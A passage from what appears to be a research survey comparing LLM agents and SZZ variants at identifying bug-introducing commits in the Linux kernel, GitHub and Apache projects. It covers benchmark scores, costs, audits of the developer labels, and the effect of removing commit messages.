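A method that considers only the blamed commits therefore misses more than two fifths of the bug-introducing commits. The kernel's thermal-zone bug belongs in the third row if the later commit counts as its origin, because that commit came after the one that wrote the deleted line. Most of the missed commits are nearby in the history of the files that the fix touched. Going back 24 commits from the blamed ones covers 80% of the older origins, and going back 14 commits from the fix covers 80% of the newer ones.

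### AgenticSZZ: a map of the nearby history

Before the agent starts, a program in AgenticSZZ blames the lines the fix changed and two lines on either side. It then collects earlier commits to the same files, walking back from both the blamed commits and the fix. It stops at 200 candidates and stores them in a graph database, which holds items and the links between them. The database records the order of the commits and which files and functions each one changed.

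The agent receives a ranked list of 20 candidate commits, with the blamed commits first, then older ones, then those between the blamed commits and the fix. The agent can look up a commit's details, follow links to other commits that touched the same code, and read up to three diffs before it names one commit. With DeepSeek-V3.2, a freely downloadable model, it reached an F1 of 0.682 on the 1,500 Linux fixes and cost about half a cent per bug.

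Shi and colleagues also ran LLM4SZZ with DeepSeek-V3.2, which helps show where the gain came from. AgenticSZZ found the right commit for 1,468 fixes in its best run, while LLM4SZZ found it for 1,176.

| Type of case | LLM4SZZ | AgenticSZZ | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git blame names the commit | 1,017 | 1,161 | 144 |
| Commit is older or newer than the blamed ones | 36 | 125 | 89 |
| The fix only adds lines | 123 | 182 | 59 |

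Much of the improvement plausibly comes from letting a model open a few likely commits and check them, though Shi and colleagues credit the graph. Half of the gain comes from cases where plain git blame already reaches the right commit and the agent only chooses better. The agent followed links in the graph about once in every five bugs, and on a sample of 416 fixes its score hardly changed when the list shrank from 20 candidates to 5. An agent without the graph scored only 0.560 on Linux, but it couldn't read diffs either. The full agent found only 125 of the more than 600 bug-introducing commits that lie outside the blamed ones.

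### AGENTSZZ: five Git commands and some advice

AGENTSZZ, the system by Lyu and colleagues, has a confusingly similar name but no graph and no prepared list. The agent works in the repository itself, through five tools that wrap standard Git commands:

- git_blame runs git blame on a file or on chosen lines of it.
- git_show displays a commit's message and diff.
- git_log_s finds commits that added or removed a given string.
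- git_log_func lists the changes to one function.
- git_grep searches the code as it stood at a chosen commit.

Lyu and colleagues advise the agent in its prompt to run git blame first on the lines the fix changed, or on the surrounding lines if the fix only adds code. If the commit it finds merely restructured the code, the agent should run git blame again from just before that commit. To choose between several suspects, it should check whether the bug would exist without each one. The agent does not have to follow this advice, but it must answer within 15 turns, and it takes 5.7 on average. Lyu and colleagues developed the tools and the advice using 50 kernel bugs that they kept out of the test.

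One kernel bug shows how searching the whole repository can help. The fix changes a driver for disk controllers. The agent runs git blame on the changed lines and reaches a commit that only replaced indirect function calls with direct ones. It then searches the code base for the function involved and finds it in a shared library that the fix doesn't touch. Searching the history for one string turns up nothing useful, so the agent traces the function that did the same job before the restructuring. This leads it to a 2017 commit, four years before the fix, that rewrote how the library handles events. The agent checks the commit against three of the library's files and correctly names it after ten turns.

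The table gives F1 scores calculated from pooled counts. The first two rows are published scores that both teams used for comparison, and Lyu and colleagues ran the test for the third.

| Method | Model | Linux | GitHub, C | GitHub, Java | Apache |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SZZ | none | 0.507 | 0.466 | 0.401 | 0.318 |
| LLM4SZZ | GPT-4o-mini | 0.588 | 0.663 | 0.587 | 0.482 |
| LLM4SZZ | GPT-5-mini | 0.593 | 0.673 | 0.616 | 0.488 |
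| AgenticSZZ | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.682 | 0.779 | 0.788 | 0.468 |
| AGENTSZZ | GPT-5-mini | 0.748 | 0.815 | 0.735 | 0.556 |

We can't tell from the last two rows which agent is better, because the teams used different models. With the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro, AgenticSZZ reached 0.779 on Linux. Both agents are weakest on Apache, partly because some of those bugs have several introducing commits and the agents usually name only one.

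Removing the written advice lowered the F1 of AGENTSZZ by about four points on Linux, Java and Apache and raised it by one point on the C projects. Shortening long command outputs before the model reads them cut the cost from $0.014 to $0.009 per bug, but AGENTSZZ scored higher without this step on three of the four sets, by seven points on the small Java set.

### Add-only fixes and origins in other files

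Lyu and colleagues also counted how many introducing commits AGENTSZZ and LLM4SZZ recovered for add-only fixes and cross-file cases, where git blame fails. A case is cross-file if none of its introducing commits appears in the history of the files the fix changed, so some fixes belong to both groups.

| Fixes | Number | Recall, LLM4SZZ | Recall, AGENTSZZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux, add-only | 263 | 39.9% | 64.2% |
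| GitHub, add-only | 37 | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| Apache, add-only | 10 | 40.0% | 53.3% |
| Linux, cross-file | 209 | 16.4% | 42.7% |
| GitHub, cross-file | 33 | 6.1% | 24.2% |
| Apache, cross-file | 34 | 9.3% | 18.6% |

The paper reports a gain of up to 300% on cross-file cases. That figure comes from the GitHub results, where the agent found eight of 33 commits (24.2%) and the pipeline found two (6.1%). The Linux results are stronger evidence. There the agent found well over twice as many cross-file origins as the pipeline, but still missed most of them.

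The two teams' results agree on add-only fixes. AgenticSZZ found the bug-introducing commit for 182 of roughly 310 (59%), and LLM4SZZ with DeepSeek-V3.2 found it for 40%, close to the 41% that Lyu and colleagues report for LLM4SZZ overall. Add-only fixes have gone from impossible to somewhat harder than average. Cross-file cases remain the main weakness, and the design of several agents prevents them from solving these cases. AgenticSZZ and the two agents by Risse and Böhme collect commits only from the files in the fix.

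### SZZ-Agent: halving the history

Risse and Böhme built SZZ-Agent, which has two stages. It starts with plain SZZ. The agent reads the fix, along with the message and diff of each commit that git blame returns, and picks the earliest commit that introduced the bug, or none.

If it picks none, or if there was nothing to blame, the second stage collects every earlier commit to the files in the fix and runs a binary search. Suppose there are 1,000 commits. The agent reads the files as they stood at the 500th, compares them with the versions just before and after the fix, and judges whether the bug is already there. If it is, the search continues in the older half. Otherwise, it continues in the newer half. After five halvings, about 31 commits remain. This is below the threshold of 33, so the agent reads the remaining diffs and messages and picks one.

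The agent was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, running Claude Opus 4.5. It could read only a folder of relevant files and diffs, not the repository itself. Risse and Böhme removed the hashes of the true commits from the folder and blocked the agent's internet access. They tested it on random samples of 200 Linux fixes and 100 GitHub C fixes, on the 75 GitHub Java fixes, and on 243 Apache fixes. The F1 scores below are averages over fixes, so they are not directly comparable with the pooled scores above.

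| Method | Linux | GitHub, C | GitHub, Java | Apache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SZZ | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| LLM4SZZ | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| SZZ-Agent | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Simple-SZZ-Agent | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

The last row exists because of a surprising result in a side experiment. On 100 recent kernel fixes, Risse and Böhme varied how many commits remained when the agent stopped halving the list and started choosing among them. Stopping at 8 commits gave an F1 of 0.76 at $0.68 per bug, stopping at 512 gave 0.81 at $0.35, and not halving at all gave 0.82 at $0.33. With only 100 fixes, a difference of one or two points is too small to be meaningful, but removing the halving cut the cost by about half with no loss of accuracy.

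This may be because one wrong judgement early in a binary search permanently discards the half that contains the commit that introduced the bug. An agent that can see all the candidates can still revise its choice.

Simple-SZZ-Agent therefore drops both stages. A program puts the whole history of the files that the fix changes into one folder. The agent gets the fix, the folder and ordinary tools for reading and searching files. On the recent kernel fixes it scored 0.82 and cost $0.38 per bug, compared with 0.81 and $0.67 for the two-stage version.

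### Why a short search string is enough

A folder can hold hundreds or thousands of commits, far more than the model could read carefully. Risse and Böhme logged the agent's searches and file reads. On average, it ran 2.7 text searches and read 9.8 files per bug. The 243 search strings had a median length of 21 characters, and nearly two thirds were plain text without special pattern symbols. About 48% of the searches used text from the lines the fix removed, and about 44% used text from the fix message.

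A fix in the AMD display driver shows the simplest case. Kernel code sometimes runs in atomic context, where it must not pause to let other work run. The driver broke this rule by calling fsleep(), which can pause. The fix replaced the call with udelay(), which keeps the processor busy until the time is up. The agent searched the folder for "fsleep" and found the commit that had added the call, a commit that was itself a repair of another display fault. Git blame would probably have found the commit too, because the fix deletes the faulty line.

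In another case, a fix to the kernel's networking code adds three lines and deletes none, so there is no line to blame. The added lines check for a null pointer, an address that points nowhere, in a function called smc_ib_is_sg_need_sync(). The fix message includes the function's name, so the agent searched for it and found the 2022 commit that introduced the function.

These strings work because they are rare. A 22-character function name occurs in very few of a thousand diffs. The search program reads all the diffs at almost no cost, and only the matching lines reach the model, which is the expensive part. This explains why Risse and Böhme found no strong link between the number of candidates and the cost, token use or number of tool calls. Accuracy also remained fairly high, with an F1 above 0.80 for folders of up to 1,000 commits and 0.72 for larger ones.

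The method depends on the fix and the introducing commit having some text in common. On the 200 Linux fixes, Simple-SZZ-Agent scored 0.89 when both commits changed the same function and 0.75 when they did not. The gap was wider on the GitHub C projects, at 0.83 against 0.57. When the two commits had no file in common, as with 5.5% of the Linux fixes and 13.2% of the Apache fixes, the introducing commit was never in the folder. The older methods had F1 scores of 0.10 or less on these fixes.

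### Claude Code with nothing but a shell

Kondo and colleagues gave Claude Code a Git repository, the commit that fixed a bug, and a short prompt asking which commits introduced the bug. The agent could only run shell commands, including any Git command. The prompt didn't suggest commands, candidate commits or an order of search. Each repository's history ended at the fix so that the agent could not read later discussion of the bug, and the researchers removed anything from the fix's commit message that would identify the answer.

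The test covered 79 Java fixes from 70 repositories in the GitHub collection. It is the only direct comparison of several agents on one model, because every method that uses a language model ran on Claude Sonnet 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. The numbers of right and wrong commits are averages over three runs per fix.

| Method | Right | Wrong | F1 | Seconds | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
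| R-SZZ | 37 | 32 | 0.500 | – | – |
| LLM4SZZ | 46.7 | 28.3 | 0.606 | 52 | $0.090 |
| SZZ-Agent | 48.7 | 25.7 | 0.635 | 113 | $0.453 |
| AGENTSZZ | 50.7 | 18.3 | 0.685 | 33 | $0.137 |
| Simple-SZZ-Agent | 55.0 | 24.0 | 0.696 | 81 | $0.266 |
| Claude Code | 61.3 | 18.7 | 0.771 | 50 | $0.166 |

Claude Code found about six more commits out of 79 than Simple-SZZ-Agent, the next-best method, and cost less. The difference is not large, but it is statistically significant (p = 0.036 after correction for multiple comparisons). AGENTSZZ and LLM4SZZ may have been at a slight disadvantage, because Kondo and colleagues set the model's reasoning effort to high for the three methods that run in Claude Code and left it unset for these two.

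The logs show that the agent searched quite differently from SZZ. Of the 1,808 Git commands in the 237 runs, 48.8% were git show, which displays one commit, and 45.1% were git log, which lists the history. Only 1.3% were git blame, the basis of nearly every earlier method. In 79.7% of the runs, the agent went from the commit history to the diffs of single commits. More than half of the runs began with a list of only hashes and the first lines of commit messages. The agent skimmed these lines for something related to the bug, much as a developer might, and opened the promising commits.

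The agent's search varied from run to run. All three runs gave the same answer in 68 cases, but they took different paths to it in 62 of those. For one bug in a program that exports data, one run opened the true commit first, checked a function that the code called and stopped. The other two opened a different commit first, read the code as it was before the fix, went back to the history and then found the right one. Wrong answers took a median of eight shell calls and right ones took five, so a long search is a mild sign that the answer is wrong.

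Kondo and colleagues then examined why the other methods missed bugs that Claude Code solved, using a corrected version of the Java set. LLM4SZZ missed 15, and in 11 of those the true commit was never among its candidates. Simple-SZZ-Agent missed six, three of them because the commit had changed other files. AGENTSZZ and SZZ-Agent each had three cases where the search began with git blame and stopped at the commit that added the faulty-looking code, although a later or related change had caused the failure. AGENTSZZ had the tools to continue, but the advice to start with git blame may have led it to a plausible answer too early.

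### Is it the model or the design?

The agents beat LLM4SZZ, but they also use newer models. Three teams checked whether LLM4SZZ would do as well with a better model.

| Method and test set | Model | F1 | Stronger or newer model | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM4SZZ, 200 Linux fixes | GPT-4o-mini | 0.64 | GPT-5.2 | 0.61 |
| LLM4SZZ, 200 Linux fixes | GPT-4o-mini | 0.64 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.65 |
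| LLM4SZZ, 1,500 Linux fixes | GPT-4o-mini | 0.588 | GPT-5-mini | 0.593 |
| LLM4SZZ, all 2,102 fixes | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.563 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.569 |
| AgenticSZZ, all 2,102 fixes | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.669 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.751 |
| Simple-SZZ-Agent, 100 recent kernel fixes | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.74 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.82 |

LLM4SZZ's score barely changes when it uses a much more capable model. This fits the error analysis by Tang and colleagues, which attributed more than half of the wrong answers to the pipeline's limited reach. The agents do score higher with a better model, and AgenticSZZ gains eight points.

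Risse and Böhme conclude that their advantage comes from the agentic approach and not from the model. This holds for the comparison with LLM4SZZ, but it doesn't show that the model is unimportant. Shi and colleagues also ran AgenticSZZ with three smaller models and compared them with a rule that uses no model. The rule returns the most recent blamed commit, or blames the neighbouring lines when a fix only adds code. It scored 0.544 on Linux. Google's Gemma 4 beat it there but not on GitHub or Apache. Devstral Small 2 and Qwen3-Coder-Next, both made for programming, scored lower than the rule on all three. The smaller models opened fewer commits before answering and tended to accept the order in which commits were listed.

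The two studies of general agents seem to contradict each other. Lyu and colleagues tested mini-swe-agent, a small open-source agent that also works by running shell commands. It used GPT-5-mini, the same model as AGENTSZZ, and scored far below plain SZZ, with an F1 of 0.149 on Linux, 0.240 on GitHub C, 0.276 on GitHub Java and 0.099 on Apache. These figures come from the paper's results table, but its text gives 0.123 for the first three and 0.011 for Apache. The table is more trustworthy because its precision and recall produce the stated F1 on every set except Linux. The Linux recall of 0.010 would give an F1 of 0.02, so that recall is probably a misprint for something near 0.08.

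This agent mostly failed to answer, whichever figures are right. On the 75 Java fixes its precision was 1.0 and its recall 0.16, so it named 12 commits, all correct, and gave no usable answer for the other 63. It had 300 seconds per bug and used 183 on average, compared with 50 for Claude Code. Lyu and colleagues attribute the failure to unfocused exploration, in which the agent ran long chains of commands without settling on a suspect commit.

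Two agents with little more than a shell scored 0.276 and 0.771 on nearly the same Java bugs. They differ in model, surrounding program, prompt and time limit. A cheap model probably doesn't explain the whole gap. MiniMax-M2.5, a cheap model, scored 0.79 on the recent kernel fixes inside OpenHands, an open-source agent program, at $0.04 per bug. But it had the prepared folder of Simple-SZZ-Agent, which removes much of the exploring. None of the four teams ran the experiment that is still needed, which would test a weak and a strong model in each of the two programs with the same bare prompt and shell.

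The Java results suggest that guidance helps a weaker model a great deal, because it keeps the search short, but holds back a stronger model that would otherwise look further. With GPT-5-mini, the special tools and advice of AGENTSZZ raised the F1 from 0.276 to 0.735. With Sonnet 5, AGENTSZZ scored 0.685 and the unguided agent scored 0.771. This is only a hypothesis, because it rests on 75 to 79 bugs and two different programs.

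### What went wrong when others reran the code

Kondo and colleagues found that the released code for SZZ-Agent and Simple-SZZ-Agent checks the answer key and stops if the true commit is not among the collected candidates. They removed the check because a developer who doesn't know the answer could not use it. The check probably had little effect on the published accuracy, since any answer would have been wrong in those cases and Risse and Böhme count them as failures. It does save money by skipping searches that cannot succeed. With Opus 4.5, an unsuccessful search cost $0.46 and a successful one cost $0.38. The check would also have raised precision calculated from pooled counts.

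Both agents scored lower in the new test than in the original. On the Java fixes, Simple-SZZ-Agent went from 0.75 to 0.696 and SZZ-Agent from 0.67 to 0.635, even though the new test used a newer model (Sonnet 5 instead of Opus 4.5). Kondo and colleagues removed more clues from the fix messages than Risse and Böhme did, which may account for much of the drop. The two tests also differ by a few fixes, and they combine the results for individual fixes differently when scoring SZZ-Agent.

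Kondo and colleagues dropped AgenticSZZ from the comparison because of its cost. In two of the first three cases it hit the resource limits, which included a cap of $5 per run. Shi and colleagues report a cost of half a cent per bug. Sonnet 5 costs more than DeepSeek-V3.2, but price alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap, and Kondo and colleagues do not say what used up the budget. In the five runs that finished, AgenticSZZ was right four times and Claude Code five times.

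Rerunning the older tools can also give different results. Higo and colleagues found that PySZZ, the standard collection of rule-based variants, gives different answers without warning in three of their 279 artificial histories with a newer version of one of its software libraries. The results of L-SZZ also shift slightly with a random setting in Python, the language it runs in. These effects are tiny compared with the accuracy gaps between agents and rule-based tools. Data loss is a slightly larger problem. Lyu and colleagues had to drop six GitHub repositories that were no longer available, and Kondo and colleagues lost two of their 81 Java fixes.

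Randomness in the agents themselves matters more for close results. Shi and colleagues saw the agents' scores vary by up to 3% between runs. Risse and Böhme tested eight combinations of model and agent program on 100 kernel fixes, and the scores ranged from 0.74 to 0.86. OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, and the same program with the larger Opus 4.5 scored 0.83. The difference is only three fixes, so the order could easily reverse in another run. Sonnet 5 is the newest model in any of these tests, and stronger ones have come out since.

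## Checks of the labels and of the models' mistakes

Every score so far counts a method's disagreement with the label as the method's mistake. That is fair only if the labels are right and people agree on what counts as the origin of a bug. Four teams reviewed individual cases by hand. Three found faulty or doubtful labels, and the fourth took the labels as given.

| Team | Cases examined | Method wrong | Label wrong or doubtful | Neither |
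|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kondo and colleagues | 22 of 79 Java fixes where Claude Code and the label differed | 6 | 7 | 9 ambiguous |
| Risse and Böhme | 13 of 100 recent kernel fixes that Simple-SZZ-Agent got wrong | 9 | 3 | 1 unexplained |
| Lyu and colleagues (AGENTSZZ) | 50 wrong answers | 50 | not checked | – |
| *LLMBisect* | all 200 kernel vulnerabilities, before the test | – | 11 | – |

### Developers who named the wrong commit

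In the test by Kondo and colleagues, Claude Code's three answers all matched the label in 57 cases, and at least one did not in the other 22. For those 22, two of the researchers compared the fix, the labelled commit and the commit Claude Code chose, and read the agent's explanations and logs. They disagreed at first about two cases and settled both by discussion.

In seven cases they concluded that the developer had named the wrong commit. For example, one fix repaired a project's Android code, but its label pointed to a commit that had changed only the iOS code. The faulty Android change was in the commit directly before it, so the developer had probably copied the wrong hash. Rosa and colleagues, who collected these labels, were unlikely to catch this error because they checked only that each message clearly blamed a particular commit, not that the commit had caused the bug.

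Kernel labels have passed code review, but Lyu and colleagues point out in the 2023 kernel study that the kernel has no bug tracker against which outsiders could check them. Typing errors also occasionally leave a tag with a hash that matches no commit. *LLMBisect* corrected 11 labels, 5.5% of its cases, but it used its own definition of an introducing commit, so some corrections may reflect a different definition rather than a developer's mistake. Risse and Böhme call three kernel labels questionable but leave the matter open because they are not kernel experts.

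These error rates are small compared with those of SZZ's labels. *ReDef* (2025), a paper on predicting which code changes contain defects, cites a finding by Herbold and colleagues that only about half of the commits SZZ marks as bug-introducing really are. But the error rates are large compared with the gaps between the best methods. On the 79 Java fixes, a flawless method would disagree with the seven wrong labels, so it could match at most 72, or 91%. If it also matched only half of the nine ambiguous labels, it would score about 85%. Claude Code's recall of 0.776 was therefore closer to the best possible score than it looked.

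### A latent fault and its trigger

Five of the nine ambiguous cases have simple explanations. In two, the same change existed as separate commits on different branches, and Claude Code named a different copy from the one the developer named. In two others, the fix addressed a code-checking tool's warning or a slowdown, and in some runs Claude Code answered that there was no bug to trace. In the fifth, the fix repaired two bugs, and the label covered only the one Claude Code did not trace.

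The remaining four concern the meaning of "introduced". Suppose commit A adds a function that computes the average value of a day's orders. It divides by the number of orders without checking for zero. The only code that calls it skips days without orders, so the program works for three years. Then commit B adds a weekly report that calls the function for every day, and the program crashes on the first holiday. The fix adds the missing check to the function. Commit A contains a latent fault, a mistake that does no harm at first, and commit B triggers it.

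Kondo and colleagues tested the affected code in all four cases. With the same input, it worked before the later commit, failed after it, and worked again after the fix. This shows that the later commit turned a dormant mistake into a failure, but it can't show which commit introduced the bug. In the example, the same test would pass on every version before commit B, although the function was wrong from the start.

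The rival definitions that disagreed about the kernel's thermal-zone bug disagree here too, and three other systems add their own:

| Paper or system | Commit that counts | Answer in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *LLMBisect* | the last one, which makes the bug triggerable | B |
| AGENTSZZ | the one with the faulty logic, not one that only exposes it | A |
| SZZ-Agent | the earliest bug-introducing commit | A |
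| Simple-SZZ-Agent | the one that first introduced the problematic code | A |
| SZZBench | every commit necessary for the failure | A and B |
| Claude Code test by Kondo and colleagues | "the commit(s) that introduced the bug", undefined | A, B or both |

The target can differ even within one paper. Risse and Böhme define the task to cover every contributing commit, so both A and B would count, but they tell SZZ-Agent to pick the earliest.

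Each rule suits a different purpose. Someone who wants to know which releases can crash needs commit B. A company that ships its own modified copy of the program needs commit A, because its copy may have other code that calls the function on an empty day and so could crash from that commit on.

The developers who wrote the labels followed no common rule. In the four Java cases, some labels pointed to the earlier commit and some to the later one, so a prompt with one fixed definition could not have matched them all. The larger collections probably contain the same mixture. Shi and colleagues found that 14.0% of labelled commits on Linux, 18.8% on GitHub and 32.9% on Apache came after the blamed ones. In one example they describe, the commit changes a configuration value and so reveals a bug elsewhere in the system. Not all of these commits are triggers, because a commit can also break working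 code by changing something next to the lines that the fix later edits.

If a label points to a trigger, an agent that correctly follows the AGENTSZZ instructions will be marked wrong. Nobody has counted how often this happens.

In the Linux kernel, 3.9% of bug fixes with a Fixes tag list more than one commit, according to *Security Fix Dynamics* (2026). But a tag that lists one commit doesn't rule out that others contributed to the bug, and Risse and Böhme concede that the idea of a single introducing commit may oversimplify a bug's history.

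### Where the models went wrong

Apart from label errors and ambiguous cases, Claude Code was at fault in six of the 79 Java cases. In four, it chose a related commit instead of the one that introduced the bug. For one of these, it named an earlier, incomplete fix, but the cause was a commit that had removed a required setting for Java's class loader, which finds and loads a program's code. In the fifth case, it didn't look into a relevant configuration change. In the sixth, it described the cause correctly but attributed the change to the wrong commit. It failed in all three runs on only two of the six bugs.

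Risse and Böhme sorted the 13 failures of Simple-SZZ-Agent on 100 recent kernel fixes as follows:

- In four cases the true commit had changed none of the files in the fix, so it was not in the folder that the agent searched.
- In three the agent found the right piece of code but confused a commit that had modified it with the one that introduced the flaw.
- Two were near misses, within three positions of the true commit in the list. In one of these, the two commits were consecutive parts of the same series of patches.
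- Three had the questionable labels.
- One was too complex for the researchers to judge.

So the agent clearly misjudged commits within its reach in only five of 100 cases. But that figure probably describes the best configuration they tested, because the split of 87 right and 13 wrong matches only the run with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the OpenHands program. Claude Code with Opus 4.5, which they used for most of their experiments, got 83 right.

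AGENTSZZ, which uses the weaker GPT-5-mini, made similar mistakes. Lyu and colleagues examined 50 of its wrong answers. In 24, the agent chose a plausible nearby commit instead of tracing the bug back to its earliest origin. In 11, it stopped at a later related commit, such as a follow-up or a restructuring. In 5, it missed an origin in another file, and in 8 it gave no answer, usually after a much longer search. They don't explain the other two in their summary.

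So in 35 of the 50 cases, the agent was looking at related commits and picked one that the label did not name. Kondo and colleagues also found most of the problems with labels in cases like these. Lyu and colleagues did not question the labels, so some of the 35 may not be mistakes.

In *LLMBisect*, a likely reason for choosing the wrong related commit is the number of suspects the model has to compare. In four cases, the model dropped the true commit while comparing the suspects on one list. Those cases had 84 suspects on average, compared with 36.5 over all cases. In three of the four, the model picked the true commit in some runs.

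The agents gave little warning of these errors. AGENTSZZ rates its confidence as high, medium or low, and it rated 40 of the 50 wrong answers "high". Lyu and colleagues do not report how many right answers were rated "high", so the rating may still be somewhat informative, but a developer can't rely on it. The amount of work an agent does is a modest clue to whether its answer is right, as it was with Claude Code on the Java fixes. In seven of the eight combinations of model and agent program that Risse and Böhme tested, wrong answers cost more than right ones.

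### The corrected Java set

Kondo and colleagues used their audit to build a cleaner test set. They corrected four of the seven wrong labels, using the code changes and, where possible, tests that reproduced the bug. They dropped the other three because the public history was not enough to identify the bug's origin or because several changes had contributed to the bug in different ways. They also dropped all nine ambiguous cases. They then rescored the saved answers on the remaining 67 fixes, without rerunning any method. Claude Code's F1 rose from 0.771 to 0.938.

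Most of this rise comes from the dropped cases. For three of the four corrected labels, Claude Code had given the corrected commit in all three runs, and for the fourth it had done so in two. The corrections therefore add 11 right answers over the three runs, or between three and four per run. The middle row of the table is calculated from these counts.

| Step | Fixes | Right answers per run | Recall | F1 |
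|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 79 | 61.3 | 0.776 | 0.771 |
| Four labels corrected | 79 | about 65 | about 0.82 | about 0.82 |
| Twelve disputed cases dropped | 67 | 63 | 0.940 | 0.938 |

After the corrections, Claude Code still missed about 14 labels per run, about ten of them on the twelve dropped fixes. Dropping those fixes is reasonable because the test requires a single right answer and they don't have one. But developers run into such bugs too, so 0.938 is the accuracy only on fixes whose origin is not in dispute.

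The other methods improved as well:

| Method (all with Claude Sonnet 5) | F1, 79 original fixes | F1, 67 corrected fixes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM4SZZ | 0.606 | 0.728 | 0.122 |
| SZZ-Agent | 0.635 | 0.758 | 0.123 |
| AGENTSZZ | 0.685 | 0.806 | 0.121 |
| Simple-SZZ-Agent | 0.696 | 0.826 | 0.130 |
| Claude Code | 0.771 | 0.938 | 0.167 |

Claude Code gained about four points more than the others, and its lead over Simple-SZZ-Agent grew from 7.5 points to 11. Some of that extra gain may come from how the audit worked. Kondo and colleagues searched for other possible culprits only where Claude Code had disagreed with the label. Where it agreed, they confirmed that the labelled commit fitted the fix but did not examine other commits, and they acknowledge that they may have missed further origins or ambiguities there. If Claude Code's answer on an ambiguous bug happened to match the developer's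 label, the bug therefore stayed in the set and counted as a success for Claude Code, while a rival that chose the other defensible commit was marked wrong.

This may have happened in practice. AGENTSZZ and SZZ-Agent were each marked wrong in three cases for stopping at the commit that had added the faulty-looking code. Some of these could be latent faults with a later trigger. Kondo and colleagues dropped four such cases in which Claude Code disagreed with the label, but they counted a similar case among its six errors. There, Claude Code named the commit that added the code and overlooked a later change that had removed timezone settings.

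By a rough calculation, Claude Code's lead over Simple-SZZ-Agent could shrink from 11 points to about 6. If Claude Code agrees with the developer in about half of all cases with a latent fault and a trigger, the 57 agreements include about four more such cases. If Simple-SZZ-Agent chose the other commit in all four, dropping them would raise its recall from 0.83 to about 0.88 and leave Claude Code's at 0.94. This is close to the worst case under these assumptions, so Claude Code would probably stay ahead, but the size of its lead on the corrected set is uncertain. A fairer audit would have examined every fix on which any method disagreed with the label.

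### Do the agents understand the bugs?

Even with perfect labels, a right answer would not show how the agent reached it, an objection Risse and Böhme raise to their own results. With a colleague, they had earlier shown that models that classify functions as vulnerable or safe can reach top scores without the skill the test is meant to measure. The functions often lacked the context needed to decide the label, and the models relied on accidental patterns.

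The same could be true of tracing bugs. A developer may have identified the origin from a bug report or by watching the program run. The agent sees neither, so some labels may be impossible to infer from the input. The agent may also find the right commit by matching text, without understanding why the code fails. For example, one kernel fix corrects a graphics driver that wrongly assumed firmware blocks always come in multiples of four bytes. The fix removes the expression "blk->size >> 2". Simple-SZZ-Agent searched the earlier commits for this expression and found the one that had added it, which a person could do without knowing what the expression means.

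In reply, Risse and Böhme claim only that the agents find the commit named by the developers more often than earlier methods do, given the same input and labels. They do not claim that the agents understand bugs. The test in their earlier work stood in for a different ability, but they argue that this test is the job itself, because in practice people want the commit that a developer would have named.

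This is a good answer for a kernel developer who needs to fill in a Fixes tag. It is weaker when the label is wrong or names only one of two defensible commits, because then matching the label is not quite what the user needs. Understanding also matters for predicting where the method will fail, because a search for shared text misses bug-introducing commits that share no text with the fix.

A few individual cases suggest that the models do more than match text. For the crash in the GSM modem driver, the explanation that *LLMBisect* quotes from its model correctly describes how the timer could restart after the clean-up had begun. In the Java case, Claude Code understood the bug and described its cause correctly, but named the wrong commit. The 11 right answers on the four corrected labels are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers looked for a better commit in those cases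 only after Claude Code had disagreed with the developer.

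## What commit messages add

SZZ and most of its variants trace a bug from the fix commit's diff and ignore its message. Tang and colleagues list this as a weakness, because developers often explain in the message how the bug arose and how the change repairs it. Language models can read both the diff and the message. In three experiments, removing the messages lowered their accuracy by 20, 8 and 2 points.

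### What a message can supply

A fix's diff may not explain how the bug occurs. For example, LLMBisect used the fix message to help trace a crash in the kernel's GSM modem driver. The kernel crashed when a late status change restarted a timer after the clean-up. The fix adds a check that makes gsm_modem_update() return an error if the connection is dead.

The lines added by the fix don't refer to the timer or the clean-up. The fix's commit message describes the whole chain of events and names the clean-up function, gsm_cleanup_mux(). That name also appears in the diff of the introducing commit, which added the timer and a line in gsm_cleanup_mux() to stop it. Searching for the name links the two commits, even though they changed no function in common.

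The message also affected how the model judged the commits. When the researchers removed the messages from its input for this bug, all seven votes went to a commit that had heavily reworked gsm_modem_update(). One of the model's explanations discusses the true commit, but it identified only a timer for sending data and no connection to the crash. All seven votes also went to the wrong commit when the researchers removed the code and kept the messages.

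A message can also show which of the changed lines matter. One LLM4SZZ example is a kernel fix that puts a lock around a loop. The diff replaces three old lines, and plain SZZ would trace all of them. According to the message, this type of loop gives no protection against other threads. Given the message and the diff, GPT-4o-mini left out the third line, a variable declaration that had to change along with the other two.

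But the model also has to see the code that a message refers to. In the Apache Accumulo example, the message pointed to the instance name, but GPT-4o-mini found the faulty statement only when it could see the whole function.

### Three experiments without messages

| Study | Bugs | Model and method | Messages removed | Score with them | Score without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LLMBisect* | 200 kernel vulnerabilities | o1-preview in a fixed pipeline | all | 91% | 71% |
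| Risse and Böhme | 100 recent kernel fixes | Claude Opus 4.5 in SZZ-Agent | the fix's only | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Kondo and colleagues | 79 Java fixes | Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | all | 0.771 | 0.751 |

The first score is the share of bugs for which the pipeline named the right commit, and the other two are F1 scores.

*LLMBisect* tested its kernel pipeline with the commit messages removed from the fixes and from every earlier commit. Errors rose from 18 or 19 (the paper gives both figures) to 58. Without the messages, the pipeline mostly can't find commits by matching words in the fix message, the model has less information when it picks the critical lines, and it has no description of the purpose of the commits it compares.

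Losing the list explains at most 15 of the roughly 40 extra errors, because only 15 introducing commits were on that list alone. In a version of the pipeline without voting, removing the list caused only six more errors. The other 25 or more errors must come from weaker choices of lines and commits. The experiment removed both the fix's message and the earlier commits' messages, so it can't separate their effects.

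The paper also reports exactly 58 errors for the full pipeline with Llama 3.1 and all messages intact. This may be a coincidence or a copying error in one of the two tables.

Risse and Böhme tested SZZ-Agent, their two-stage agent, on 100 kernel fixes from September 2025 to January 2026, withholding the fix's commit message, its diff, or both.

| What the agent received | Precision | Recall | F1 |
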